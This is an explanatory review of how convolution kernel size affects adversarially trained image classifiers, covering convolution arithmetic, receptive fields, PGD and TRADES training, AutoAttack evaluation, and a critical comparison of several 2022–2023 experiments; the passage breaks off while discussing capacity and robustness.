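# Kernel size and large-kernel convolutions in adversarially robust networks

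## Kernels, receptive fields and adversarial training

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing many small grids of learned weights, called kernels or filters, across it. The kernel size, k, is the side length of the grid, so a kernel with k = 3 covers a 3×3 window of pixels at a time. For most of the 2010s, designers of image classifiers kept to k = 3. In 2022 two groups showed that larger kernels make ordinary classifiers more accurate. Their results did not show how larger kernels affect a classifier under adversarial attack, where someone makes small, deliberate changes to an image so that the network mislabels it. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered in this way. Most of the controlled experiments on kernel size in adversarially trained networks date from 2022 to 2024, and understanding them requires some arithmetic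 about convolutions and some knowledge of how researchers measure robustness.

### Convolutions and their cost

The input to a convolutional layer is a stack of two-dimensional grids, or channels; a colour photograph has three. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the operation as a sliding window. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight in the kernel by the input value beneath it and adds the products to get one value of the output grid, called the feature map. The layer uses the same weights at every position, so the number of weights does not depend on the size of the image. Adding zeros around the border (padding) keeps the feature map from shrinking. For a k×k kernel with odd k, a border (k − 1)/2 cells wide makes the output the same size as the input, so a designer can replace a 3×3 kernel with a 7×7 one without changing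 any other layer.

In a standard convolution, every output channel reads every input channel, so a layer with a k×k kernel and C channels in and out has k²·C² weights. A grouped convolution splits the channels into g groups that do not mix, which divides the count by g. A depthwise convolution has one group per channel, so each filter reads a single channel and the layer has k²·C weights. With 256 channels in and out, a standard convolution has 65,536k² weights and a depthwise convolution has 256k², excluding biases.

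| Layer | Weights | k = 3 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | k²·C² | 589,824 | 3,211,264 |
| Grouped, g = 4 | k²·C²/4 | 147,456 | 802,816 |
| Depthwise | k²·C | 2,304 | 12,544 |
| Depthwise followed by 1×1 | k²·C + C² | 67,840 | 78,080 |

Increasing k from 3 to 7 multiplies the values in each of the first three rows by 49/9, or about 5.4. In absolute terms, however, the standard layer gains 2.6 million weights and the depthwise layer about ten thousand.

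The last row is the relevant one in practice, because a depthwise layer never combines information from different channels, so another layer has to. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a family of small classifiers for phones that follow each depthwise layer with a standard 1×1 convolution, which mixes channels but not positions. In the 256-channel example, the 1×1 layer has 65,536 weights whatever k is, so enlarging the depthwise kernel from 3×3 to 7×7 increases the total weights in the two layers by only 15%.

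Each weight in a convolutional layer is used in one multiplication and one addition at every position of the feature map. If the two count as one operation, a layer's FLOPs equal its number of weights times the number of positions. Howard and colleagues give the example of a standard 3×3 layer with 512 channels on a 14×14 map, where 2.36 million weights times 196 positions gives 462 million operations. The depthwise and 1×1 pair that replaces this layer has 0.27 million weights and needs 52.3 million operations.

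A weight adds more FLOPs early in a network, where the maps are large. A 56×56 map has 64 times as many positions as a 7×7 map. Two networks with the same number of weights can therefore differ widely in FLOPs, and researchers have to choose which quantity to hold fixed for a fair comparison. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu et al., 2023) fixed the total number of weights, whereas *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu et al., 2022) compared depth and width at equal FLOPs.

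### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can influence it. In the first layer, that region is the kernel's window. Each further layer with a k×k kernel that moves one cell at a time (stride 1) widens the region by k − 1 pixels, so after n such layers its side length is 1 + n(k − 1). Three 3×3 layers give 1 + 3·2 = 7, the same as one 7×7 layer. Matching a single 31×31 layer takes fifteen 3×3 layers. Layers with a larger stride shrink the feature map and make the region grow faster.

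Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used this equivalence to argue for small kernels. With C channels throughout, three standard 3×3 layers have 27C² weights, while one 7×7 layer has 49C², or 81% more. The stack also applies a nonlinear function three times instead of once. To test small kernels, they replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in one of their networks with a single 5×5 layer, which raised the error by 7%. That comparison changed depth along with kernel size, as any swap that keeps the receptive field constant must.

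The argument that stacking small kernels saves weights depends on standard convolutions. When each block pairs a depthwise convolution with a 1×1 convolution at 256 channels, three 3×3 blocks use 203,520 weights and one 7×7 block uses 78,080, because the 1×1 layers hold most of the weights and the stack needs three of them. Once designers moved to depthwise layers, a large kernel could widen the receptive field with fewer weights than a stack of small ones.

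A unit's *effective* receptive field is the part of its receptive field whose pixels appreciably influence its output. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured this influence by the gradient of the unit's output with respect to each pixel. By their analysis, the effective receptive field grows faster with kernel size than with depth. Older papers, including Simonyan and Zisserman's, use "effective receptive field" for the plain receptive field.

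### Adversarial training

An attack needs a limit, since otherwise the attacker could replace the whole image. The usual limit is an ℓ∞ budget ε, which lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to ε. Researchers write ε as a fraction of the pixel range, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. This budget is common on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand classes, 4/255 is more common. Changes of this size are hard for a person to notice.

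Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the defence as a min-max problem. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x whose correct label is y. Training then seeks

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the perturbation δ within the budget that hurts most. The outer minimum is the defender's, to find weights for which even that perturbation does little harm.

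Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point inside the budget, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to within ε of the original. It repeats this several times, ten in the case of PGD-10. Adversarial training runs the attack on each batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch as if it were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this update for smooth functions. Neural networks with the usual activation functions do not satisfy its conditions exactly, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss still fell steadily.

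Adversarial training is slow because each PGD step requires a full forward and backward pass. Training with ten steps takes about eleven times the compute of normal training, which helps explain why experiments that vary kernel size under full adversarial training tend to be small. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, while the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after normal training. By 2022, Huang and colleagues had reached 61.1% robust accuracy on a harder test without extra training data.

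That harder test is AutoAttack. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack. It is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where a weaker one failed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found several reasons plain PGD can miss adversarial examples. Its fixed step size can be a poor choice, and the gradient of its usual loss, cross-entropy, can round to zero when a network is very confident, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. They made PGD far more effective against one CIFAR-10 model by dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions.

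AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted it as the standard evaluation and listed more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Many architecture studies still report only PGD-10 or PGD-20 because AutoAttack takes a lot of compute. Their results are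 probably good enough to rank similar networks trained the same way, but less reliable as measures of absolute robustness.

#### Fast training and two kinds of overfitting

Fast adversarial training replaces the PGD loop with a single gradient step of size ε, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Peng and colleagues used such a recipe to train a robust ResNet-50 in 15 epochs, which took under 13 hours. Because this gives less robustness under AutoAttack than multi-step training, they used it for quick comparisons of components and retrained their final networks with the full multi-step method.

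A single-step attack is strong only if the loss is close to linear within the perturbation budget. When it is not, training can produce a network whose loss is low where the single step lands and high elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues had already found that networks trained on FGSM images at a large ε fitted those images but had no robustness to PGD. Later work calls the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. Peng and colleagues describe it as an abrupt fall in training loss with a jump in training accuracy, and they encountered it as they made their networks deeper and narrower. Architecture therefore affects the risk of this failure, so a comparison of kernel sizes under fast training may partly reflect which networks happened to stay stable.

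Robust overfitting develops more slowly and also affects multi-step training. Robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then declines on the test images. Huang and colleagues name early stopping as the remedy, which means keeping the network from before the decline. Anyone comparing two networks needs to know whether the figures come from the best epoch or the last, since a larger network might lose more robust accuracy between those epochs.

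#### Worst-case perturbations and natural shifts

In the literature on image classifiers, "robust" can refer to either natural or adversarial robustness. Natural robustness is a network's average accuracy under changes such as blur, noise, poor light or an unfamiliar style like a sketch or painting, none of which are chosen to fool the network. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst change within a budget, such as 8/255, picked separately for each image by someone with access to the network's gradients. A blur may move pixel values much further than 8/255 and still do less damage than an attack too faint to see. Good results on one kind of robustness are therefore weak evidence about the other, and a claim that large kernels make a network "more robust" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was measured.

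### The return of large kernels

Large kernels were in use before small ones became the preferred design. AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in vision in 2012, had 11×11 kernels in its first layer. *Are Large Kernels Better Teachers than Transformers for ConvNets?* (2023) also lists the Inception networks, which stacked 1×7 and 7×1 kernels, and a 2017 design for labelling every pixel of an image, which used kernels as large as 25×1 and 1×25. Stacks of 3×3 layers became the preferred design after 2014, helped by Simonyan and Zisserman's argument and by efficient implementations on graphics processors.

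The challenge came from vision transformers, which replace convolution with attention, an operation that lets each position draw on a wide window or the whole image. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked how much of the transformers' lead came from attention itself. They changed a ResNet-50 step by step toward a transformer's design, keeping it convolutional throughout, to produce ConvNeXt. In one step, they tried kernel sizes of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in the depthwise layer. According to *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025), this layer is the only part of a ConvNeXt block that combines neighbouring positions, so its kernel size alone determines how far the block reaches. ImageNet accuracy rose from 79.9% at 3×3 to 80.6% at 7×7 with FLOPs roughly unchanged, and larger kernels brought no further gain.

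The gain is smaller than it looks because it only reversed an earlier loss. Moving the depthwise layer to a narrower part of the block, to make room for large kernels, had cut accuracy from 80.6% to 79.9%. The 7×7 kernel brought accuracy back to 80.6%, with about a tenth fewer FLOPs than before the move.

Two months later, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used much larger kernels in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*. Their network, RepLKNet, has four stages with depthwise kernels of 31×31, 29×29, 27×27 and 13×13. It has 10.4% more weights and uses 18.6% more FLOPs than the same network with 3×3 kernels throughout. Its ImageNet accuracy was 0.96 points higher, and its score on a segmentation benchmark, where the network labels every pixel, was 3.12 points higher.

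Enlarging the kernels does not reliably work on its own, though. When Ding and colleagues put 13×13 kernels into MobileNet V2, a network designed for phones, accuracy rose by 0.77 points in the version with shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Without shortcuts, accuracy fell from 68.67% to 53.98%. Training a 3×3 kernel in parallel with each large one and merging the two afterwards also helped. The later paper *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024) recommends using small kernels in blocks added to deepen a large-kernel network, on the grounds that a few large kernels already give enough receptive field.

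These results all come from normally trained networks. They show that k is worth varying and that depthwise layers make this computationally practical, but they don't show how k affects adversarially trained networks.

### Kernel size and network size

The effect of kernel size is harder to isolate under adversarial training, because such training favors larger networks in general. Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on handwritten digits, starting with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, then doubling the network repeatedly. Under PGD training, the smallest networks assigned every image to the same class, although normal training could make them accurate classifiers. The adversarial loss fell as the networks grew. Their explanation is that a network needs more capacity to keep a whole box of perturbed images around each example on the correct side of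 its decision boundary, because that boundary has to be more intricate than one that only separates the examples themselves.

Enlarging a standard kernel adds this kind of capacity. Moving from 3×3 to 7×7 multiplies the layer's weights by 5.4, and Peng and colleagues report that it increases ResNet-50 from 25.56 million weights to 75.86 million. If the larger network is more robust, the cause may be the wider window or the extra fifty million weights.

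Enlarging a network's kernels without increasing its parameter count requires removing weights elsewhere. A 7×7 layer with the same 589,824 weights as a 256-channel 3×3 layer has only about 110 channels, so the experiment compares a wide network with small kernels to a narrow one with large kernels. Removing layers instead changes the depth, which itself affects robustness. Depthwise kernels, which filter each channel separately, largely avoid this problem because they have far fewer weights than the 1×1 layers. However, results for depthwise networks may not apply to the standard convolutions in the residual networks that most work on adversarial training has used.

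## Kernel-size grids on small images

The simplest test of whether kernel size matters under adversarial training is to fix a network and a training recipe and vary only the kernel size k. Two papers published in 2023 did this on small photographs. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained 64 combinations of kernel sizes on each of three datasets and concluded that 3×3 was still the best choice. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, trained one small network at four kernel sizes, with and without adversarial training. They reported a large benefit from larger kernels, which they described as contrary to the earlier result. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in training method and attack budget.

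### The 64-network grid

The networks in the larger experiment have a 3×3 stem followed by three stages of residual blocks. On 32×32 images, the feature maps are 32×32 in the first stage, 16×16 in the second and 8×8 in the third. Huang and colleagues varied each stage's kernel size independently over 3, 5, 7 and 9, which gives 4³ = 64 networks. They trained all 64 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same format with 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes of 64×64 images), keeping all other settings at the paper's defaults.

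They trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Standard adversarial training uses only perturbed images. TRADES keeps an ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for any change in the prediction under attack:

min over θ of E [ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

Here f(x) is the set of class probabilities the network predicts for image x, and CE is the cross-entropy between f(x) and the correct label y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that changes the prediction most, whether or not the original prediction was right. The weight β, set to 6 here, controls how much clean accuracy the network gives up for stability.

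Huang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs at a perturbation budget of 8/255, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epoch 75 and again at epoch 90. They generated the training attacks with ten PGD steps on the CIFAR datasets and seven on Tiny-ImageNet. They tested each network at the same budget with FGSM, PGD-20, AutoAttack and CW-40, a 40-step attack whose loss compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the wrong ones. They averaged the results over runs with different random seeds.

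Larger kernels did not reliably improve robust accuracy on any of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the colour scale for AutoAttack accuracy runs from 47.0% to 50.5%, while seed-to-seed variation for a comparable network in the same paper is about 0.3 points, so some choices of kernel size probably lower accuracy by around three points. The results do not establish that 3×3 kernels are always best, because the heat maps have no numbers in their cells and the text does not name the best combination. A mixed network, such as one with 5×5 kernels in one stage and 3×3 in the others, may have come out slightly ahead.

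### How large the networks were

Huang and colleagues do not give the depth or width of the networks in the grid, and their description of the set-up defines both as variables with no default. The accuracies don't fit WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the channels of the original narrow design. WRN-28-10 is a standard test network in this field, though, and the paper's overview figure shows the effect of kernel size next to a WRN-28-10 baseline.

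| Dataset | AutoAttack accuracy in the grid (lowest to highest mark on the colour scale) | AutoAttack accuracy of the paper's 3×3 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0–50.5% | 51.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.0–24.6% | 25.35% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.0–14.0% | 16.25% |

The baseline figures come from the same paper's comparison of normalisation methods and nearly match its scores for WRN-28-10, which are 51.66% on CIFAR-10 and 25.26% on CIFAR-100. One of the 64 networks in the grid has 3×3 kernels everywhere, so if the grid had used WRN-28-10, that network should have scored about 51.5% on CIFAR-10, above the top of the scale. The best network in the grid could be slightly above the highest mark, but not by enough to close the gap on any dataset.

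The grid therefore probably used smaller networks than WRN-28-10, although another difference in the set-up could also explain the lower scores. The computation required is a plausible reason for using smaller networks. A WRN-28-10 with 9×9 kernels in all three stages would have about 326 million weights and need 47 billion operations per image, compared with maximums of 296 million and 39.4 billion among the figures the paper lists for its other networks. Because the grid probably used smaller networks, it is uncertain how well its results apply to the large networks at the top of robustness leaderboards.

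### Nine times the weights

The number of weights in the grid grew with kernel size. In a network built from standard convolutions, changing every 3×3 kernel to 9×9 multiplies the weights by nine (81/9), apart from a few small layers whose size doesn't change. Extra capacity usually helps under adversarial training, so the comparison favoured large kernels, yet they did not win consistently. This is stronger evidence against them than a loss at equal size would have been. If a 9×9 network only matches a 3×3 network, the 3×3 network is the better choice because it uses about a ninth of the weights and compute.

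Other results in the same paper give a rough idea of how much nine times the weights should have helped. Under the same TRADES recipe, Huang and colleagues found that going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, which has 7.3 times as many weights, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.66% to 52.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.26% to 26.12% on CIFAR-100. Making a network deeper and wider in the usual way therefore raised robust accuracy by about one point, so the large-kernel networks missed only a modest gain. When Huang and colleagues trained 343 networks that differed only in depth and 512 that differed only in width, the rank correlation with robust accuracy was 0.56 for depth and 0.22 for width. They concluded that more blocks or channels do not automatically bring more robustness, though 0.56 looks like a fairly clear trend.

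Where the extra weights went matters too. Each stage of a wide residual network halves the side of the feature map and doubles the number of channels, so the third stage holds about three quarters of the weights, while each stage accounts for about a third of the FLOPs. In a WRN-28-10, raising k from 3 to 9 would add 13 million weights if done only in the first stage and 221 million if done only in the third. Huang and colleagues found that, among networks of the same total width, those with a wide third stage ranked last. A 9×9 network puts most of its additional weights in the stage where additional width helped least. These results don't show whether a 9×9 kernel is a poor use of weights in general or only in the third stage. The per-stage grid must contain some of the answer, and a table of its 64 scores would be more useful than the heat maps.

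Small images also limit what a large kernel can do. A WRN-28-10 with only 3×3 kernels has a receptive field 109 pixels wide, more than three times the width of a CIFAR image, so the theoretical receptive field is not the bottleneck, though the effective receptive field might be. In the third stage, a 9×9 kernel is wider than the 8×8 feature map. By direct count, 48% of its multiplications use padding rather than features, compared with 16% for a 3×3 kernel. If the padding is zeros, the multiplications that use it contribute nothing.

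### Robust overfitting as an explanation

Perhaps large kernels do help, but robust overfitting hides the benefit. Networks with larger kernels have more capacity to memorise perturbed training images, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Robust overfitting typically starts soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and this recipe continues for 25 epochs after that cut. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the grid's scores come from the best epoch or the last one. If they come from the last, the 9×9 networks may have lost more robustness to overfitting than the 3×3 networks.

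The main evidence against size alone causing severe overfitting here is that WRN-70-16, with 267 million weights, beat the smaller WRN-28-10 when trained on the same data with the same recipe. Results are more mixed under standard adversarial training. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy under CW-40 fell from 52.95% for a 128-million-weight network to 50.52% for WRN-70-16, while accuracy under PGD-20 rose slightly. The largest networks may therefore be somewhat fragile under some recipes.

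Gavrikov and Keuper also provide evidence against robust overfitting as the explanation. They kept the best epoch of each run and still found almost no gain beyond k = 5. However, their networks were far smaller, and small networks overfit less. Robust overfitting could account for about a point of the shortfall, but it probably isn't masking a large benefit from larger kernels.

One training recipe may also not suit every kernel size. Huang and colleagues found that the ranking of activation functions depends on the recipe. With their baseline training, ReLU was at least as good as smoother functions in most cases, but the smoother functions did better with a longer recipe of 400 epochs that also averaged the weights over training. They also had to exempt some parameters from weight decay, a penalty on large weights, before the smooth functions worked well. The kernel grid seems to have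 used only the baseline recipe, with a weight decay of 0.0002 for every network. A 9×9 layer has nine times as many weights as a 3×3 layer, and the best weight decay for one may not be the best for the other.

### The test on enlarged images

Large kernels might offer little benefit on small images, so Huang and colleagues also tested enlarged ones. They upsampled CIFAR-10 images to 64×64, 96×96 and 128×128 pixels, and Tiny-ImageNet images to 96×96 and 128×128. This time all three stages used the same kernel size. For images larger than 64×64, the first block of the first stage used a stride of 2 to limit the size of the feature maps.

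Larger kernels began to help noticeably when images were enlarged to 128×128, particularly on Tiny-ImageNet. However, robust accuracy was consistently lower on the enlarged images than on smaller ones, whatever the kernel size. Since large kernels clearly helped only on the enlarged images, the paper concludes that 3×3 remains the preferred choice.

That reasoning is sound for a practitioner who has 32×32 images. It is less informative about photographs that are large to begin with, because upsampling adds pixels but no detail. Upsampling also makes the attacker stronger, because the budget applies to each pixel separately. Enlarging a 32×32 image to 128×128 gives the attacker sixteen times as many values to change, each by up to 8/255. Gavrikov and Keuper raise the same issue and report that, in networks without padding, enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 48×48 lowered clean accuracy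 after adversarial training from 67.40% to 47.80%. Accuracy under APGD-CE, the automatic version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss, fell from 38.60% to 31.50%.

On CIFAR-10, large kernels may also help at 128×128 because they restore the coverage that upsampling took away. With the stride of two, the first-stage maps are 64×64, so each cell corresponds to half a pixel of the original image. A 3×3 kernel on that map covers one and a half original pixels, and a 7×7 kernel covers three and a half, about as much as a 3×3 kernel does on the original image. This explanation does not work for Tiny-ImageNet, where the benefit was clearest, because its first-stage maps are 64×64 both at the original size and at 128×128. Large kernels might smooth the enlarged image better at the first strided layer, but the experiment cannot confirm this. The ImageNet experiments are a better test because they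 use photographs with real detail at higher resolution.

### Four kernel sizes and four kinds of padding

Gavrikov and Keuper mainly studied padding, the border added around a layer's input. They noticed that successful attacks often put unusually large or small changes near the edges of an image, where padding has the most influence. Since a larger kernel needs a wider border, they also varied kernel size, which produced a second grid.

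They compared four ways to fill the border. Zero padding, the usual choice, fills it with zeros. Reflect padding mirrors the image at its edge, replicate padding copies the outermost pixels outward, and circular padding wraps around to the opposite side. They combined each mode with kernel sizes of 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the border grew from one cell at k = 3 to four at k = 9.

They used ResNet-20, which has 20 layers and between 16 and 64 channels. It is small by the standards of this field, with about 0.27 million weights at k = 3 and 2.4 million at k = 9. They trained each configuration on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs with ten random seeds, both normally and adversarially. For the adversarial runs they used fast adversarial training, with a single FGSM step at 8/255. The table gives each configuration's mean accuracy under AutoAttack.

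| Training | Attack budget | Padding | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 8/255 | Zeros | 36.88% | 37.48% | 37.42% | 37.49% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | Reflect | 36.82% | 37.12% | 37.26% | 37.25% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | Replicate | 35.91% | 37.30% | 37.08% | 36.89% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | Circular | 32.09% | 32.34% | 30.16% | 31.09% |
| Normal | 1/255 | Zeros | 8.52% | 17.69% | 29.06% | 39.18% |
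| Normal | 1/255 | Reflect | 5.79% | 12.33% | 24.35% | 34.81% |
| Normal | 1/255 | Replicate | 4.90% | 11.12% | 24.55% | 36.39% |
| Normal | 1/255 | Circular | 4.69% | 10.44% | 17.86% | 30.52% |

#### After adversarial training

With zero padding, going from 3×3 to 5×5 kernels gained 0.6 points, and larger kernels gained nothing more. With replicate padding, the gain was 1.4 points at k = 5 but shrank at larger k. Reflect padding gained 0.4 points over the whole range. Circular padding, by far the worst choice after adversarial training, lost a point. Gavrikov and Keuper also averaged robustness over separate attacks, including some with a different kind of budget, and found that it rose with k, though only very slightly from k = 5 on.

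With zero padding, clean accuracy rose more than robust accuracy, from 71.84% at k = 3 to 73.72% at k = 5, and then levelled off. Added capacity could explain both gains. A network with 0.27 million weights is small enough that capacity probably limits it under adversarial training, and 5×5 kernels give it 2.8 times as many weights. The experiment does not include a 3×3 network widened to the same number of weights, so it cannot show whether adding channels would have helped as much.

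Padding size is a second confound because it grows with k. To isolate its effect, Gavrikov and Keuper removed padding from the 3×3 network. After adversarial training, this lowered clean accuracy from 71.84% to 67.40% and accuracy under APGD-CE from 40.22% to 38.60%. They hypothesize that larger kernels matter more for robustness than larger borders do, but they ran the padding-free networks only at k = 3.

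The study's three other weaknesses concern how it trained, selected and tested its networks. First, it used single-step training, which is prone to catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a case at the same budget, 8/255, in a much larger network. A WRN-28-10 trained with plain FGSM kept 84.89% clean accuracy but scored 0.00% under AutoAttack. The same method scored 61.58% at 4/255. Gavrikov and Keuper kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD, so they would have avoided a collapsed network, but a checkpoint saved before an early collapse has had less training. If the epoch of collapse depends on k, so does the amount of training behind each number in the table.

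They also chose those checkpoints on the test data. This inflates every robust accuracy somewhat, because the selected epoch is partly the one that happened to suit the test images. The inflation is probably similar at every kernel size, so it affects the scores themselves more than the comparison between sizes. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) avoided this problem by selecting the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on 1,024 validation images under a 20-step PGD attack.

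Finally, the attacks covered only 1,000 test images, so a gain of 0.6 points is six images. A single accuracy of 37% has a standard error of about 1.5 points at that sample size, and averaging over ten seeds does not remove it, because every seed is tested on a similarly limited number of images. If all the networks were tested on the same 1,000 images, comparisons between them are more reliable than this suggests. Even so, the data fit a small real benefit at k = 5 and no benefit about equally well.

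Absolute robustness was also low, with AutoAttack accuracy of about 37%, roughly ten points below the weakest networks in the CIFAR-10 grid of Huang and colleagues. Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that neither their network nor their training is state of the art. They expect the results to carry over to other residual networks but don't guarantee it for different architectures.

#### After normal training

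The normally trained networks behave quite differently. With zero padding, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 8.52% to 39.18% as k went from 3 to 9, while clean accuracy fell from 90.26% to 88.22%. AutoAttack accuracy also rose steeply with the other three padding modes.

The normally trained 9×9 network scored higher under AutoAttack than an adversarially trained one (39.18% against 37.49%), but it is not more robust, because the two figures come from different attack budgets. The original table doesn't state the budgets, but they can be inferred from other results in the paper. Gavrikov and Keuper used two budgets for this kind of attack, 1/255 and 8/255. At the high budget, they report, all normally trained networks fell below random guessing, which is 10% for ten classes, and most fell to nearly zero. The 39.18% must therefore come from the low budget. In their low-budget tests, the 3×3 network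 with zero padding scored 15.23% under APGD-CE and 13.87% under FAB. Its ensemble score of 8.52% is consistent with both, since an ensemble counts an image as lost if any one attack succeeds.

Any perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the adversarially trained 9×9 network's true accuracy at 1/255 must be at least as high as at 8/255. It is probably far higher, nearer the network's clean accuracy of 73.51%. A large kernel makes a normally trained network harder to fool only with changes of about one brightness step per pixel, so it does not replace adversarial training. The same question of attack budget applies to other studies of normally trained networks.

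The best choice of padding also depends on how robustness is measured. Zero padding had the best AutoAttack accuracy at every kernel size, but it was never the best after adversarial training when Gavrikov and Keuper averaged the results of their attacks. AutoAttack starts with APGD-CE, the attack that zero padding resists best, and runs the later attacks only on images the network still classifies correctly. They see this as a reason to report each attack separately. Separate results help explain why a design improves robustness, but a defender facing an attacker who can choose the method should still care most about the ensemble's worst-case result.

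### How far the two studies disagree

In discussing their normally trained networks, Gavrikov and Keuper wrote that their finding ran contrary to that of Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues' grid contains no normally trained networks, and all its attacks used a budget of 8/255. Gavrikov and Keuper's normally trained networks fail at that budget at every kernel size. There is no condition in which one study found a large benefit and the other found none.

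Where the two experiments overlap, on networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their results nearly agree. Neither found a steady improvement with kernel size. They differ on the step from k = 3 to k = 5, which helped slightly in the ResNet-20 with zero padding but gave no general gain in the larger grid. The small network's need for more weights could explain this difference, as could six test images classified correctly by chance. Training methods might also contribute, since one study used ten-step attacks with the TRADES loss and the other used single-step attacks.

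The two experiments have different flaws, so their agreement is some evidence against a large benefit from k = 7 or k = 9. The TRADES grid used strong multi-step training on three datasets but may have suffered from robust overfitting. The ResNet-20 experiment kept the best epoch and averaged over ten seeds, but it used weak training and one small network. Either experiment could easily have missed a benefit of half a point. Neither matched the number of weights across networks, and both used images of at most 64×64 pixels before upsampling, so they leave open whether larger kernels help at a fixed parameter budget or on larger images.

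### Work from 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no direct replication of either grid from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent experiment is in an appendix to *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025), which studies neural ODEs, networks that treat their layers as steps in solving a differential equation. It compares 5×5 and 7×7 filters on handwritten digits under random noise, FGSM and PGD. The experiment was designed to check whether the proposed regularisation still helps at other filter sizes, and it includes no 3×3 network trained with PGD. Even the unregularised networks had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs under the strongest PGD attack, so small effects of k would be hard to see.

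Larger kernels are also used in work on certified robustness, which aims to prove that no perturbation within a budget changes the prediction. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 network designed for certified robustness, with larger kernels in its blocks to capture more spatial context. The network differs from the accuracy-oriented version in several other ways, so the improvement in robustness cannot be attributed to the kernels.

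Newer defences still tend to start from 3×3 designs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a module to ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, whose residual blocks use 3×3 kernels, and tests it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Experiments like this compare defences on a fixed backbone, so they are not evidence for or against the 2023 results on kernel size.

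## Kernel size against depth and width at equal parameter counts

In both grids on small images, the number of weights grew with the kernel, so any gain could have come from the larger kernel or from the larger network. Peng and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate the two in their 2023 RobArch study, which adversarially trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet. In two sets of comparisons, they added a fixed number of weights to a network through larger kernels, more channels or more layers. Larger kernels improved robustness the least at 46 million weights and made the network worse at 104 million.

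### The case for controlling capacity

Evidence that model size alone changes robustness dates from the first large experiments with adversarial training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noticed that a deeper version of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, gained more from adversarial training. Because the added layers changed several things at once, they then kept the architecture fixed and multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy on attacked images to accuracy on clean ones.

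Kurakin and colleagues measured the ratio of accuracy on adversarial examples to accuracy on clean ones. In their adversarially trained networks, this ratio kept rising through the largest size tested, while in normally trained networks it peaked at an intermediate size. This evidence is limited because they trained on single-step attacks, and the resulting networks had little resistance to iterative ones. At a budget of 8/255, the strongest iterative attack left 3.0% accuracy. The trend with size also had exceptions under iterative attacks.

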